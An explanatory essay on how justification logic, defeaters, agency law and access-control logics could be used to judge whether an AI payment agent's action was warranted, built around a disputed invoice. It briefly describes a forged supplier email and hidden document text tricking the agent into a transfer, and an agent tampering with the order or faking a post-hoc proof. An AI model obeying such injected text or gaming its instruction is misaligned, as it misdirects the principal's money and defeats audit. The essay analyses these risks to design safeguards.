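# Logics of evidence and justification as tools for judging AI agents' actions

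## What it means for a request to warrant an action

Logics of evidence and justification are formal languages for recording both what someone believes or does and why. Justification logic, which grew out of the study of mathematical proof, gives each reason its own symbol. Evidence models describe what a person can reasonably believe when their sources conflict. Argumentation frameworks show which arguments attack which others and which ones someone can accept together.

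Logics of evidence and justification might help people check the conduct of AI agents. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions for a person or organisation, its principal. The principal or an auditor may later need to establish that an action was warranted, meaning that the principal's request and the evidence together gave sufficient reason for it and nothing defeated that reason. People routinely make such judgements about employees without formal logic. It is much less clear whether a formal language can express them precisely enough for a machine to check. The example of one small payment illustrates most of the difficulties.

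### An invoice that almost matches

Ana tells her agent, "Pay today's Acme invoice if it matches our order." The order is for 40 chairs at €50 each, and the invoice is for 40 chairs at a total of €2,000. But the invoice lists a different bank account from the one in Ana's supplier record, and an email in Acme's name says the account has changed. The delivery note lists 38 chairs.

The agent can pay €2,000 to either the recorded account or the new one. It can pay €1,900, the price of 38 chairs, but it must still decide which account to use. It can also ask Ana.

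Most people would probably ask Ana. Explaining why is harder than it looks, because the invoice matches the order and she mentioned no other condition. Any standard that requires the agent to ask her in this case must also let it pay an ordinary invoice without asking, or there is no point in having an agent.

### How asking gives a reason

Acme may have had a claim to the money all along, but the software had no reason to move it until Ana sent her message. In *Reason-Giving and the Law*, Enoch shows how requests differ from other ways of giving people reasons. You can point out a reason that somebody already had, such as the damage that an angry scene would do to a university department. You can also change the facts so that an existing reason applies. For example, a grocer who raises the price of milk gives her customers a reason to buy less, because they already had a reason to save money.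 A request seems different. When Enoch asks a colleague to read a mediocre draft on a topic that doesn't interest them, an example that also opens *Giving Practical Reasons*, the colleague gains a reason to read it that they didn't have before. In Enoch's analysis, the asker intends to give a reason, intends the hearer to recognise this, and intends the reason to depend on that recognition.

The intention isn't enough by itself. Enoch borrows the case of a dictator's son who "orders" you to do something, and whose father will brutalise innocent people if you refuse. You should comply to protect those people, but not because the son told you to, since you have no standing reason to do as he says. Enoch concludes that a successful request depends on a standing reason to do what the requester asks, within limits.

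In the invoice records, Ana's message is a request, and the agent has a standing reason to act on it because it works for her. The email in Acme's name gives the agent no such reason, even if its author phrased it as an instruction, because Acme has no authority to direct Ana's money. The email can only be evidence about where Acme now banks. A language model receives both messages as text, which makes them easy to confuse.

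Weltman (2022), in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, denies that requests create reasons. On this view, if someone asks you for the salt, you have a reason to pass it because they want it. The request only informs you that they want it, and you would have the same reason if you had found out some other way. Weltman admits that "almost nobody likes" this account, but argues that it is simpler than its rivals and handles insincere requests better.

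A usable standard of warrant needs something that Ana communicated, wherever the reason to pay ultimately comes from. If Weltman is right, an agent that correctly guesses from Ana's habits that she wants Acme paid has as good a reason to pay as one that she told. That may be true, but it would make a bad rule for payments, because an agent that guessed wrong could offer the same defence and Ana would have no message to cite against it.

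Lewis (2018), in *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests*, adds that a request, unlike a command, attempts to create a reason without creating an obligation. Ana's words could be either a request or a command. The difference hardly affects whether paying is warranted, because both supply a reason to pay. It matters if the agent doesn't pay and Ana wants to know whether it failed to meet an obligation.

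### Six tests

American agency law addresses the same problem with human agents. Under the general principles set out in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to take that action, and the belief fits what the principal has communicated. This definition contains four of the six tests below: who asked, for what, on what evidence, and when. The other two, on defeaters and motive, draw more on philosophy.

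1. The right principal asked. Ana did. Neither Acme nor the author of the email counts.
2. The action falls within what she asked. Paying the invoice does, and renegotiating it does not.
3. The agent believes on good evidence that her conditions hold. She set one condition, the match with the order, so the agent needs to have looked at both documents.
4. No defeater stands. A defeater is a consideration that outweighs a reason or removes its support. The changed account and the two missing chairs are the candidates.
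5. All this still holds when the agent acts, which may be hours after Ana wrote.
6. The agent acts for that reason, and not for some other one that happens to recommend the same payment.

A request also covers some actions it doesn't mention. Under the rule in Open Casebook, an agent has authority for acts that the principal designated or implied, and for acts "necessary or incidental" to her objectives as the agent reasonably understands them. Someone you ask to fix your brakes can choose which socket to use without consulting you, but your request doesn't authorize them to open a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Looking up the supplier record and asking Ana a question are both incidental to paying Acme. Paying €1,900 is harder to fit within her request, because she asked the agent to pay an invoice, and a part payment opens a dispute with the supplier, which is a different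 job.

Legally, Ana can withdraw the agent's authority, but the withdrawal takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. The authority also ends, even if she says nothing, once circumstances ought to lead the agent to conclude that she would no longer agree. The second rule is harder for software to follow, because an agent can easily check an inbox for a cancellation but needs judgement to notice that two missing chairs might have changed her mind.

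These rules fit language models imperfectly, and borrowing them doesn't make a model an agent in law. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer science and law both have robust ways of handling under-specified instructions, but computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty and to the third parties who deal with an agent. *AI Agents are not ready* is more suspicious of the analogy, because an AI system has several layers of control, and each can introduce commercial or adversarial preferences that diverge from the user's interests. Ana's agent may in effect take orders from someone else too, which is a good reason to record who gave each order, as logicians do when they write "Ana says F". Kolt (2026) doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. If Kolt is right, the motive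 test will be the hardest to apply, because a payment record shows what the agent did but not why.

### Outweighing a reason and removing its support

A reason can count in favour of an action without settling whether you ought to do it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. Philosophers call these pro tanto reasons. What you ought to do overall depends on whether either reason defeats the other. If neither does, you may tell the joke, but it isn't true that you ought to.

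Ana's request is a pro tanto reason to pay €2,000. The missing chairs are a pro tanto reason not to pay, since money is easier to withhold than to recover. But her condition is still met, because the invoice matches the order regardless of how many chairs were delivered.

Weighing doesn't cover every case. Some philosophers hold that certain moral reasons, such as that an act would kill an innocent person, "silence" the opposing reasons instead of outweighing them. A company rule against changing a supplier's account based on an email would work in a similar way. It would stop the email from counting as a reason to change the account, rather than add a reason against the change.

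Epistemologists similarly distinguish two ways a belief can lose its justification. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field, but the owner tells her that there are no sheep there. She now has a rebutting defeater, a reason to think her belief is false. A visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, then learns that red lights are shining on them. The visitor now has an undercutting defeater, which removes the reason for thinking the widgets are red without showing that they aren't. In *Undercutting Defeat*, McGrath describes defeat in general as a case where the old ground remains but no longer justifies the belief, and notes that a defeater may reduce the belief's support without eliminating it.

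Both kinds appear in the invoice case. The agent starts from the supplier record and believes that Acme banks at the recorded account. The email rebuts that belief. If the agent then finds that the email came from an address Acme has never used, this undercuts the email and restores the original belief, although none of this evidence proves that the account hasn't changed. Argumentation frameworks represent each of these steps as one argument attacking another.

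The email could be a forgery, and the agent might never find out. Epistemologists have a well-known case like this. You see Tom Grabit steal a library book. His mother says that he was abroad and that his identical twin was in the library, but she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. Those who treat defeaters as facts about the world can dismiss her testimony as misleading and say that you knew all along that Tom stole the book. The agent can't dismiss evidence this way, because it has the email but doesn't know whether it is genuine. The defeaters that matter for warrant are therefore the ones the agent has or could readily find.

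It is debatable how far "readily" extends. Gilbert Harman imagined a friend who really is in Italy but, as a trick, arranges for you to get letters saying that he is in San Francisco. The letters sit unopened in your pile of post. Some philosophers think that they already keep you from knowing he is in Italy, because they are so close to hand. An unread message from Ana raises the same issue. For payments, it is sensible to count the message, since reading the inbox takes almost no effort.

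Another dispute is over whether an unsupported belief can be a defeater. Suppose the agent comes to believe, on no evidence, that Ana has cancelled. Alvin Plantinga holds that even an unwarranted belief can defeat a warranted one, and William Alston denies it. Alston's rule seems right about whether there was good reason to pay. Plantinga's rule also captures the fact that an agent that believes Ana has cancelled and pays anyway has made a serious mistake, even if it had no evidence for the belief.

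On the current facts, asking Ana clearly passes, but none of the payments does. Paying €2,000 to the recorded account comes closest. Some companies pay in full and claim for shortages later, and if Ana's does, the missing chairs are a much weaker reason against that payment. But the agent doesn't know whether it does, and the question about the account would remain either way.

### Permission, obedience and luck

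Ana's bank may let the agent pay anyone up to some limit, but that permission has no bearing on whether this invoice should be paid. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent who loses actual authority still has apparent authority for as long as outsiders can reasonably believe the actual authority continues. A payment can therefore bind Ana even if it isn't warranted.

Doing what a request says is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting with warrant. An agent that sends €2,000 to the new account because the invoice matches and names that account has done what Ana's words told it to do, but it lacks warrant because it has not resolved the conflict between the email and the supplier record. An agent that stops to ask her has not yet done what she said, but asking may be the only warranted action.

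An action's outcome doesn't settle whether it was warranted. Suppose, leaving aside the missing chairs, that the new account really is Acme's. An agent that paid into it on the strength of the email alone got lucky, like the person in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example who reads the correct time off a stopped clock. If the agent instead called Acme on the number in the supplier record and a dishonest employee confirmed a false account, the payment may still have been warranted, even though the money was lost.

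This stems from a disagreement about "ought". Judith Thomson imagined that, by an unforeseeable coincidence, flipping your light switch will cause a flash of lightning next door and burn your neighbour. Given all the facts, you ought not to flip it, but given what you know, you may. Thomson thought that the facts determine what you ought to do, which many others find hard to accept. The six tests judge an action by the evidence, as the law does when it requires a reasonable belief rather than a true one. An auditor would do well to record the verdict based on all the facts separately, since Ana also cares about what actually happens to her bank balance.

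The motive test also needs a distinction between normative reasons, which favour an action, and motivating reasons, which the agent acts on. A corrupt Chancellor might bring in a sugar tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it but isn't her reason. In Enoch's version, which involves a request, you read the draft only because the head of department overheard the request and you want to keep her happy. The reason that explains an action can differ from both of these. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity. She has been faithful, so what explains the killing is his belief that she hasn't. Similarly, if an AI agent is fooled by a forged email, what explains its action is its belief that the email is genuine.

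We often care about people's motives because they affect how much praise someone deserves. A person who runs into a burning house to save a child, but only for the reward, deserves less. The invoice agent's motive matters instead because it affects how the agent will handle later invoices. An agent that pays every bill from a known supplier without opening the order would satisfy Ana's condition today by accident, and would also pay tomorrow when the invoice is wrong.

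### What "the agent believes" leaves out

The formula A → B means "if A then B" and is false only when A is true and B is false. A possible world is a complete way that things might be. The agent is unsure whether Acme has changed its account, and also whether 38 or 40 chairs arrived, because delivery notes can be wrong. Ignoring other differences, this gives four possible worlds. Logicians write □F, "box F", for "the agent believes F", which is true when F holds in every world that the agent thinks possible. TheMstatement M, "the invoice matches the order", holds in all four worlds, so □M is true. The statement C, "Acme's account has changed", holds in only two of them, so the agent believes neither C nor its negation, which fits its uncertainty about the account.

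The box obeys a principle called closure under consequence:

□(A → B) → (□A → □B)

If A → B and A both hold in every world, then so does B. The agent therefore believes everything that follows from its beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011), this principle leads to many of the problems of logical omniscience, the unrealistic assumption that believers have drawn every consequence of their beliefs. A real agent can have both the order and the invoice and never compare them.

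Classical logic is also monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. From "the invoice matches" and "if it matches, the agent ought to pay", it follows that the agent ought to pay, even after someone adds the delivery note, the email and a police report about the email. Ordinary justification isn't monotonic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roderick Chisholm observed that evidence e can make a hypothesis evident while e together with some further d does not. Every defeater is a d of this kind, so a monotonic logic can't represent one without some addition.

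The box also hides reasons. Ask people how they know that Abraham Lincoln was tall and they will mention books and photographs. They won't reply that he was tall in every situation compatible with their knowledge, yet that is all that □F can express. Suppose one agent compares the documents. Let Q be "the order and the invoice both come to 40 chairs and €2,000". By closure:

□Q and □(Q → M), therefore □M

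Another agent never opens the order and relies on the premise that Acme's earlier invoices all matched. If that premise replaces Q, the inference still ends in □M. Suppose several of those earlier invoices turn out to have been wrong. The agent that relied on them should then give up M, while the agent that compared the documents can keep it. □M is the same for both agents, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Justification logic distinguishes them by writing t:M, where t is the particular reason for believing M.

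## Recording who asked and on what authority

The formula t:M ties a belief to a reason, but paying an invoice also requires an order from someone entitled to give it. A file server is in much the same position as Ana's agent. When it receives a request to delete a file, it has to establish who sent the request (authentication) and whether to trust that sender on the matter (authorization). *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) develops a logic for this kind of decision, and most later work in the field builds on it or reacts to it.

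### Says, controls and speaks for

The basic formula, "A says s", records that principal A made statement s. "Principal" is broader here than in agency law and covers anything that can be the source of a statement, including Ana, Acme, the agent, an email address and a cryptographic key. The statement can be a fact or a command, and the notation doesn't distinguish them.

"A controls s" abbreviates (A says s) → s. If Ana controls a statement, it holds whenever she makes it. If the statement is a command, the system obeys her.

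"A speaks for B" means that whatever A says, B says too. The relation is reflexive and transitive, so everyone speaks for themselves, and if A speaks for B and B for C, then A speaks for C. The calculus adds these rules to ordinary propositional logic:

- If s is a theorem, then so is A says s.
- A says (s → t) → ((A says s) → (A says t))
- (A speaks for B) → ((A says s) → (B says s))

Let m be "the invoice matches the order" and p be "payment of this invoice is approved". The program that releases Ana's money, the payment service, can then reason as follows:

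1. Ana says (m → p), from her message
2. Ana controls (m → p), from company policy
3. (Ana says (m → p)) → (m → p), which is line 2 written out
4. m → p, from lines 1 and 3
5. m, from comparing the two documents
6. p, from lines 4 and 5

This uses only propositional logic. The special rules are needed to establish line 1, because the service never sees Ana. It sees a message signed with some key K. Suppose that a certification authority S, a body that vouches for whose key is whose, says that K speaks for Ana, and that the service trusts S on such matters. Then:

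- S says (K speaks for Ana), and S controls (K speaks for Ana), so K speaks for Ana
- K says (m → p), so Ana says (m → p)

### What the email lacks

Let c be "Acme now banks at the new account" and X be the address that sent the email. The record starts with "X says c". The service can infer c from this if X speaks for Acme and Acme controls c. It's reasonable to accept that Acme controls c, since a supplier usually knows where it banks. But nothing shows that X speaks for Acme.

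Acme's name in the sender line gives at most X says (Acme says c), which Abadi and colleagues treat as a statement by the compound principal "X quoting Acme". Anyone can quote Acme, so this doesn't show that Acme said c. If the email also claims that X is Acme's new official address, that claim too comes only from X. Evidence that X speaks for Acme has to come from a source the company already trusts about Acme, such as a certification authority or someone who answers the phone number in the supplier record.

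Even a genuine email wouldn't approve the payment, because the company never gave Acme control of p. In *Non-Interference in Constructive Authorization Logic*, Garg and Pfenning proved a general result of this kind for their own access-control logic. If a policy doesn't mention a principal and has no rules that apply to every principal, nothing that principal says can affect what follows from the policy. An email from an unknown address can't make p provable, however persuasive it is. It may still fool the model that reads it, so this protects Ana only if the payment service checks the proof itself.

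The logic doesn't help if a thief gets into Acme's real mailbox. The service would still have good reason to believe that the address speaks for Acme, and would validly derive a false conclusion about the account.

### Delegating to the agent

Ana could delegate by declaring that the agent speaks for her. This is simple but dangerous, because if the agent says p, then Ana also counts as saying p, even if she knows nothing about it. If hidden text in a document tricks the agent into approving a transfer, the transfer counts as Ana's order. An auditor who finds "Ana says p" in the record can't tell whether Ana or the agent asked for the transfer.

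Abadi and colleagues prefer a compound principal, "B for A", that keeps both names. "Agent for Ana says p" means that the agent says that Ana says p, and that Ana has delegated to the agent. The bank can then give "agent for Ana" fewer powers than Ana. In their example, a file server refuses to let a workstation known to be malicious read a user's files, even though the user has logged in there. A principal can also reduce its own powers by taking on a role. A system manager, for instance, can work as a normal user most of the time to avoid serious mistakes. A company can also require a joint signature, so that Ana and her colleague control a large payment only together.

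Someone also has to decide who can delegate. Under the "hand-off" axiom, if A says that B speaks for A, then B does speak for A. Abadi and colleagues declined to adopt this as a general rule because A can be a group, although the axiom seems harmless when A is a person. If Ana speaks for the finance department, she could use the axiom to make her agent speak for the whole department, and so could every other member.

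A narrower delegation is usually better. *Permission to Speak* (Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues, 2009) expresses it as permission to say a particular thing: if A says that B is permitted to say s, and B says s, then A says s. Ana could permit her agent to say only m, that the invoice matches. The agent's finding would then count as hers and could lead to payment through her conditional instruction, but if the agent simply said p, it would have no effect. On this account, an unrestricted "speaks for" is permission to say something false, since every statement follows from a falsehood.

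### What saying something commits Ana to

The second rule in the list above is closure under consequence, which also caused trouble when belief was modelled as a box. For "says", it commits Ana to everything that follows from her statements, including consequences she hasn't noticed. Some of these are merely odd. For example, "pay the invoice or burn it" follows from "pay the invoice", which is a version of Ross's paradox.

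Contradictions are worse. If Ana approves the payment at noon and forbids it at one o'clock, and the record keeps both statements without their times, then Ana says both p and not-p. Because her statements are closed under logical consequence, she then says everything. This doesn't affect unrelated principals, but it affects everything she controls, which may include every payment from her account. A cancellation therefore has to replace the earlier order in the record.

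One solution is to drop closure. Abadi's *Calculi for Access Control* mentions a proposal by Halpern and van der Meyden to treat "says" as a record with no special rules. The logic then attributes to Ana only what she actually said. This is good for an audit trail, but somebody else has to work out what follows from her statements.

Most researchers have instead added axioms. The most contested is s → (A says s), which means that every principal says every truth. An example in *A Modal Deconstruction of Access Control Logics*, by Garg and Abadi, shows its practical use. An administrator controls whether a file is deleted, and says that it should be deleted if Bob says so. Bob says so. To apply the administrator's rule, the system needs "the administrator says that Bob says so", which the new axiom provides. Ana's case is similar if company policy gives her control of p rather than of m →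 p. She never said that the invoice matches, so the derivation fails in the 1993 calculus. With the new axiom, the fact m yields Ana says m, closure yields Ana says p, and her control of p yields p.

In classical logic the axiom has an alarming consequence. Let d be "40 chairs arrived", and suppose Ana says d.

1. Either d or not-d, by the classical law of the excluded middle.
2. If d, then what Ana said is true.
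3. If not-d, then by the new axiom Ana says not-d. She also says d, so by closure she says everything.

So anyone who makes one false statement counts as having said everything. If only 38 chairs arrived, Ana's innocent mistake about the delivery counts as her approval of every payment she controls.

Garg and Abadi use constructive logic, in which a proof of "d or not-d" has to contain a proof of one or the other. The payment service hasn't counted the chairs, so it can't take step 1. In *Access Control in a Core Calculus of Dependency*, Abadi (2006) defends the choice by describing such a logic as "a type system for evidence", since we often have evidence for neither a statement nor its negation. Garg and Pfenning also want proofs to contain their evidence as directly as possible. Garg and Abadi also say their approach validates hand-off, and they prove that a computer can always decide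 whether a formula is provable, using memory polynomial in the formula's length.

Constructive logic doesn't remove the danger completely. Once the service accepts as a fact that 40 chairs did not arrive, it no longer needs step 1, and step 3 still follows. It is safer to record the delivery note as "the warehouse says not-d", which doesn't attribute the words to Ana. Garg and Pfenning advise against negation in access policies for another reason, which is that a system might grant access because it failed to find a record held on another site.

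The new axiom also changes the meaning of "A says s". Abadi points out that it now means that the system can conclude s by combining A's statements with what the system already believes, rather than that A uttered s. In Abadi's calculus, "A says that B says s" even implies "B says that A says s". That may simplify access decisions, but an auditor needs to know who was quoting whom, so they should keep the original signed messages alongside anything derived from them.

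Genovese, Giordano and colleagues, in *Logics in Access Control*, compare several of these axioms and build four logics from different combinations of them.

| Axiom | What it means for Ana | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| A says (s → t) → ((A says s) → (A says t)) | She says whatever follows from her statements | All the logics named here |
| s → (A says s) | She says every truth | Garg and Abadi; Abadi; Garg and Pfenning; two of the four logics in Genovese and colleagues |
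| (A says s) → (B says A says s) | Everyone reports what she says | The other two logics in Genovese and colleagues, as a weaker substitute for the row above |
| (A says A says s) → (A says s) | If she says that she says it, she says it | Garg and Abadi |
| A says ((A says s) → s) | She says that her own statements are true | Two of the four logics in Genovese and colleagues |
| (A says (B speaks for A)) → (B speaks for A) | She can appoint anyone to speak for her | An axiom in Garg and Abadi; derivable in Genovese and colleagues; not adopted by Abadi and colleagues |

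The 1993 rules, together with a policy that gives Ana control of the whole conditional, seem the best choice for her purposes. They yield p without attributing to her facts she may never have heard of.

### Permission, control and trust

Genovese and Garg argue in *New Modalities for Access Control Logics* that "says" is used for too many purposes, and they add separate operators for permission, control and trust.

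Genovese and Garg object that a conclusion such as "read file 1" doesn't specify who may read it, so a proof based on Bob's credentials works for anyone. Likewise, p means that the payment is approved but doesn't specify who may make it, so two agents could each derive p and make the same payment to Acme. Genovese and Garg write P_A s for "A is permitted s", which at least ties the approval to one agent.

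Control, written C_A s, is stronger than permission, because it implies permission and also lets A pass control on to somebody else. Someone who controls the deletion of each of two files also controls the deletion of both, but permission to delete each file shouldn't imply permission to delete both, because one may be the backup of the other. Similarly, once Ana has checked the two accounts, she might permit her agent to pay Acme at either one but not both.

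The third addition separates hearsay from trust. Suppose Ana says that payment is approved if the agent says that the invoice matches. The agent then adopts its own rule that any invoice from a known supplier matches. By closure, once the agent says that Acme is a known supplier, it also says that Acme's invoice matches, and Ana's approval follows even though nobody opened the order. Genovese and Garg's remedy is "A ratified s", which means that A says s and that the principal relying on the statement has chosen to trust it. In their example, a human resources department has one rule that all administrators are doctors and a mistaken one that all employees are doctors. The administrator of the patient records can ratify only the first rule, so that ordinary employees don't get access to the records. Ana could similarly ratify conclusions that her agent draws from comparing the documents but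 not those it draws from the supplier's name, although the agent could still lie about having compared them.

### Messages that carry their reasons

So far, the payment service has had to find the proof. In 1999 Appel and Felten proposed proof-carrying authentication, in which the requester supplies a proof and the recipient only has to check it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later used the idea to open office doors with mobile phones. In the example in Abadi's slides, Jon's phone needs a proof that Mike says to open a door. It can't construct one, so it sends a request for help to Mike's phone. Mike can supply the missing credential by naming Jon as his student, or by delegating to him the right to open that one door.

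*Evidential Authorization*, by Blass, Gurevich and colleagues, applies the same principle to every message. In its language, Evidential DKAL (Distributed Knowledge Authorization Language), each principal works out what it knows without a central engine and sends messages directly to the others, with a justification attached. The justification for "A said s" is A's cryptographic signature on that statement, and for anything else it is a derivation from signed statements in a logic that all the principals share. The recipient checks the signatures and the steps of the derivation, and rejects the message if any fail.

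Their main example is a clinical trial. A physician wants to read the record of patient 10, and a key manager holds the cryptographic keys to all the records. The key manager knows the organisation running the trial, but not necessarily the hospitals it has hired or the physicians who work there. The physician sends a signed request together with a proof built from these materials:

- The trial organiser's signed statement that, for patient numbers in a certain range, it lets the hospital decide who may read the records
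- The hospital's signed statement that this physician may read the records in a smaller range
- Proofs that 10 lies in both ranges

It follows that the organiser has authorised the physician to read record 10, so the key manager sends the key. The key manager doesn't need a database of hospitals or physicians, but it does need an up-to-date list of anyone who has lost their rights. Storing so little also limits what someone could extract from it by bribing a technician or getting a court order.

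The organiser can also control how far its authority can be delegated. If it requires that the hospital "said" somebody may read a record, the hospital has to sign that statement itself. If it requires only that the hospital "implied" this, the hospital can delegate the decision further.

This design suits Ana well. Her agent could send the payment service her signed instruction, the signed order, Acme's signed invoice, and a proof that 40 chairs at €50 each come to €2,000. The service could then check that the invoice matches the order without trusting the agent's reasoning, which is useful when the agent is a language model. But a signature shows only who made a statement, not whether it is true. The warehouse can sign a note saying that 38 chairs arrived when 40 did.

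Another problem is that the agent can send a flawless proof and never mention the email, because Blass and colleagues don't restrict which justification a sender chooses. The service might not learn of the email even if X sent it there directly, because this version of the language handles only messages that come with justifications. Blass and colleagues recognise that this limit doesn't suit every situation. An emergency operator shouldn't believe every anonymous call, but shouldn't ignore them either. Ana's agent should likewise treat the email as grounds for asking her.

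### Applying the six tests

These logics work very well for the test of who asked. They can trace an order from a signature to a key and from the key to Ana, and show exactly where the email's chain breaks. They can also check Ana's condition if the order and the invoice reach the payment service as signed statements and the comparison is simple enough to prove.

These logics handle defeaters much less well, because all the derivations above are monotonic. Ana could add "and no supplier record is in dispute" to her instruction, but she would have to think of every defeater in advance. Dinesh and colleagues allow exceptions by adding a separate non-monotonic component, in which one rule can depend on another rule not having applied. They take this approach for convenience and leave a proper treatment of nested statements to future work.

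The 1993 calculus also needs additions to handle time. It has no timestamps and doesn't explain how anyone knows that a message is recent, so a thief could send Ana's signed instruction again tomorrow. Abadi and colleagues do offer a practical safeguard for a user who walks away from a workstation. The workstation deletes a special delegation key, which makes the user's delegation certificate useless even though it remains valid. Later systems build change into the logic. *Stateful Authorization Logic* lets policies depend on the state of the system and includes a case study on access to sensitive US intelligence information. In *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization*, Arden et al. replace the fixed trust relationships of Abadi's 2006 calculus with ones that can change.

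The motive test cannot be applied, because a proof of p shows only that there was a good reason to pay. The agent could have decided to pay out of habit and constructed the proof afterwards.

Whether the payment falls within Ana's request depends on how that request is written as a formula. Once someone has written it as m → p, a computer can check that p follows from m → p and m. But Ana wrote "Pay today's Acme invoice if it matches our order", and p includes neither an amount nor an account.

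## Turning the request into a formula

Every derivation so far started from a formula that somebody had already written. But Ana wrote an English sentence, and a person or a program had to decide that it meant m → p. If they got it wrong, the payment service will produce a valid proof of something Ana didn't mean. The translation also turned Ana's order ("Pay") into a statement, p ("payment of this invoice is approved").

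### Orders are neither true nor false

People plainly reason with orders, yet logic seems unable to deal with them. This puzzle is called Jørgensen's dilemma after Jørgen Jørgensen, who was the first to point it out, according to *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?*. *Imperatives, Logic of* (Vranas 2010) gives the example of a restaurant sign telling people not to enter unless they have a reservation and are properly dressed. If you tell a well-dressed stranger not to enter without a reservation, your order seems to follow from the sign. But in a valid argument the conclusion has to be true if the premises are, and orders are neither true nor false.

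Ana's agent reasons this way when it goes from "Pay the invoice if it matches" and "It matches" to "Pay the invoice".

The usual reply is to replace truth with something that orders can have. One candidate is satisfaction. You satisfy "Pay" by paying and violate it by not paying. Another is bindingness. Vranas calls an order binding if there is an undefeated reason to satisfy it, which is very close to what it means for a request to warrant an action.

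Satisfaction is easier to check, but it gives strange results. Suppose one order implies another whenever satisfying the first guarantees satisfying the second. Then, to adapt one of Vranas's examples, "If an invoice is under €5,000, pay it" implies "If an invoice is under €10,000, pay it", because anyone who pays an invoice under €5,000 has paid one under €10,000. An agent that reasoned like this could keep raising its own spending limit. Requiring instead that nobody can violate the conclusion without violating the premise doesn't help. "Pay Acme" would then imply "If you don't pay Acme, delete the supplier records", since an agent that pays Acme can't violate the second order.

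Bindingness fits our intuitions better, but without a formal account of reasons, it is hard to tell which inferences preserve it. Vranas proposes, roughly, that order B follows from order A if every reason that supports A also supports B.

Ana's case is harder still because it combines an order with a fact. Vranas wrote in 2010 that "no satisfactory definition of validity exists in the literature" for arguments of this kind. The obvious definition counts some bad arguments as valid. It requires only that the conclusion be satisfied whenever the facts hold and the orders in the premises are satisfied, so if the agent is about to pay a thief, "Pay the thief" follows from that fact and Ana's order.

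Another reply is to turn the order into a statement about what is required, such as "The agent must pay the invoice if it matches". This statement can be true or false, so ordinary logic applies. Vranas objects that "You must run" implies that you have a reason to run, while the bare order "Run" doesn't. The difference is useful to an auditor, who must establish, among other things, whether Ana's order gives the agent a reason. The 1993 access-control calculus keeps the two separate by recording Ana's words under "says" and relying on company policy to get from them to an approved payment. That avoids Jørgensen's dilemma and is probably the best option for payments, but somebody still has to decide what to write after "says".

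### Three readings of one sentence

Let a be "the agent pays the invoice in full" and r be "the agent pays for the chairs that arrived", and write !A for the order "see to it that A". Ana's request could mean:

- m → !a, a conditional order. If the invoice matches, pay it.
- !(m → a), an order to make a conditional true. See to it that if the invoice matches, it gets paid.
- m → !r, a conditional order that reflects an unstated purpose. If the invoice matches, pay for what arrived.

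Vranas (2008), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I*, argues that there are three ways a conditional order can turn out. You satisfy "If you love me, kiss me" if you love and kiss the speaker, you violate it if you love but don't kiss them, and you avoid it if you don't love them. Vranas represents an order as a pair of propositions, one for satisfaction and one for violation. Writing ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the three readings become:

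- m → !a is ⟨m ∧ a, m ∧ ¬a⟩
- !(m → a) is ⟨m → a, m ∧ ¬a⟩
- m → !r is ⟨m ∧ r, m ∧ ¬r⟩

The first two have the same violation condition and differ only when the invoice doesn't match. The table assumes that the delivery note is right and 38 chairs arrived.

| What the agent does | m → !a | !(m → a) | m → !r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays €2,000 | Satisfies | Satisfies | Violates |
| Pays €1,900 | Violates | Violates | Satisfies |
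| Changes the order to 38 chairs, so that the invoice no longer matches, and pays nothing | Avoids | Satisfies | Avoids |
| Pays a different invoice that never matched its order | Avoids | Satisfies | Avoids |

If Ana's request means !(m → a), an agent that tampers with her order has done what she asked. If it means m → !a, the agent has only avoided the request, and the request gives it no reason to tamper. This is a good argument for m → !a. Some philosophers, however, deny that anyone can avoid a command. They say that you satisfy "If it rains, run" whenever it stays dry, which would remove this difference between the two formulas.

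The last row is more worrying because none of the three formulas forbids paying an invoice that doesn't match, which is surely what Ana most wanted to prevent. When people give instructions about money, "if" usually means "if and only if". Vranas treats "Smile if and only if you are happy" as two orders: smile if you are happy, and don't smile if you aren't. Ana's request needs a second part too, ¬m → !¬a. The law supplies this part even if she never says it. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent has a duty to act only within its actual authority. A formal system can do the same by forbidding everything that the formula doesn't authorise.

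The purpose reading may be closest to what Ana wants, since most people don't want to pay for chairs they haven't received. But that's a guess, and it's wrong if her company pays in full and claims for shortages later. The agent therefore has better reason to ask her than to pay a different amount.

### What a reasonable agent would understand

Agency law relies on what the agent reasonably understood rather than on a formula. Under the Restatement's rule, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), if the agent knows what the principal means by certain words, that meaning applies. Otherwise the agent should interpret them as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, the facts it has notice of and its duty of loyalty. If Ana once told her agent that an invoice "matches" only when the delivery note agrees too, this invoice doesn't match. Even if she never said so, the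 agent has to read her request in a context that includes the delivery note and the email.

Implied authority is the legal term for authority to do things that a request doesn't mention, such as choosing a socket to fix the brakes. In another of Open Casebook's examples, Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books, so Adam has authority to sign a purchase contract. But if the seller is Paul's enemy from junior high school, and the contract requires Paul to arbitrate his claims over the bullying he suffered there, Adam has no authority to sign it. Both actions are "signing a purchase contract", but they differ in a detail, as do paying Acme at the recorded account and paying "Acme" at the new one.

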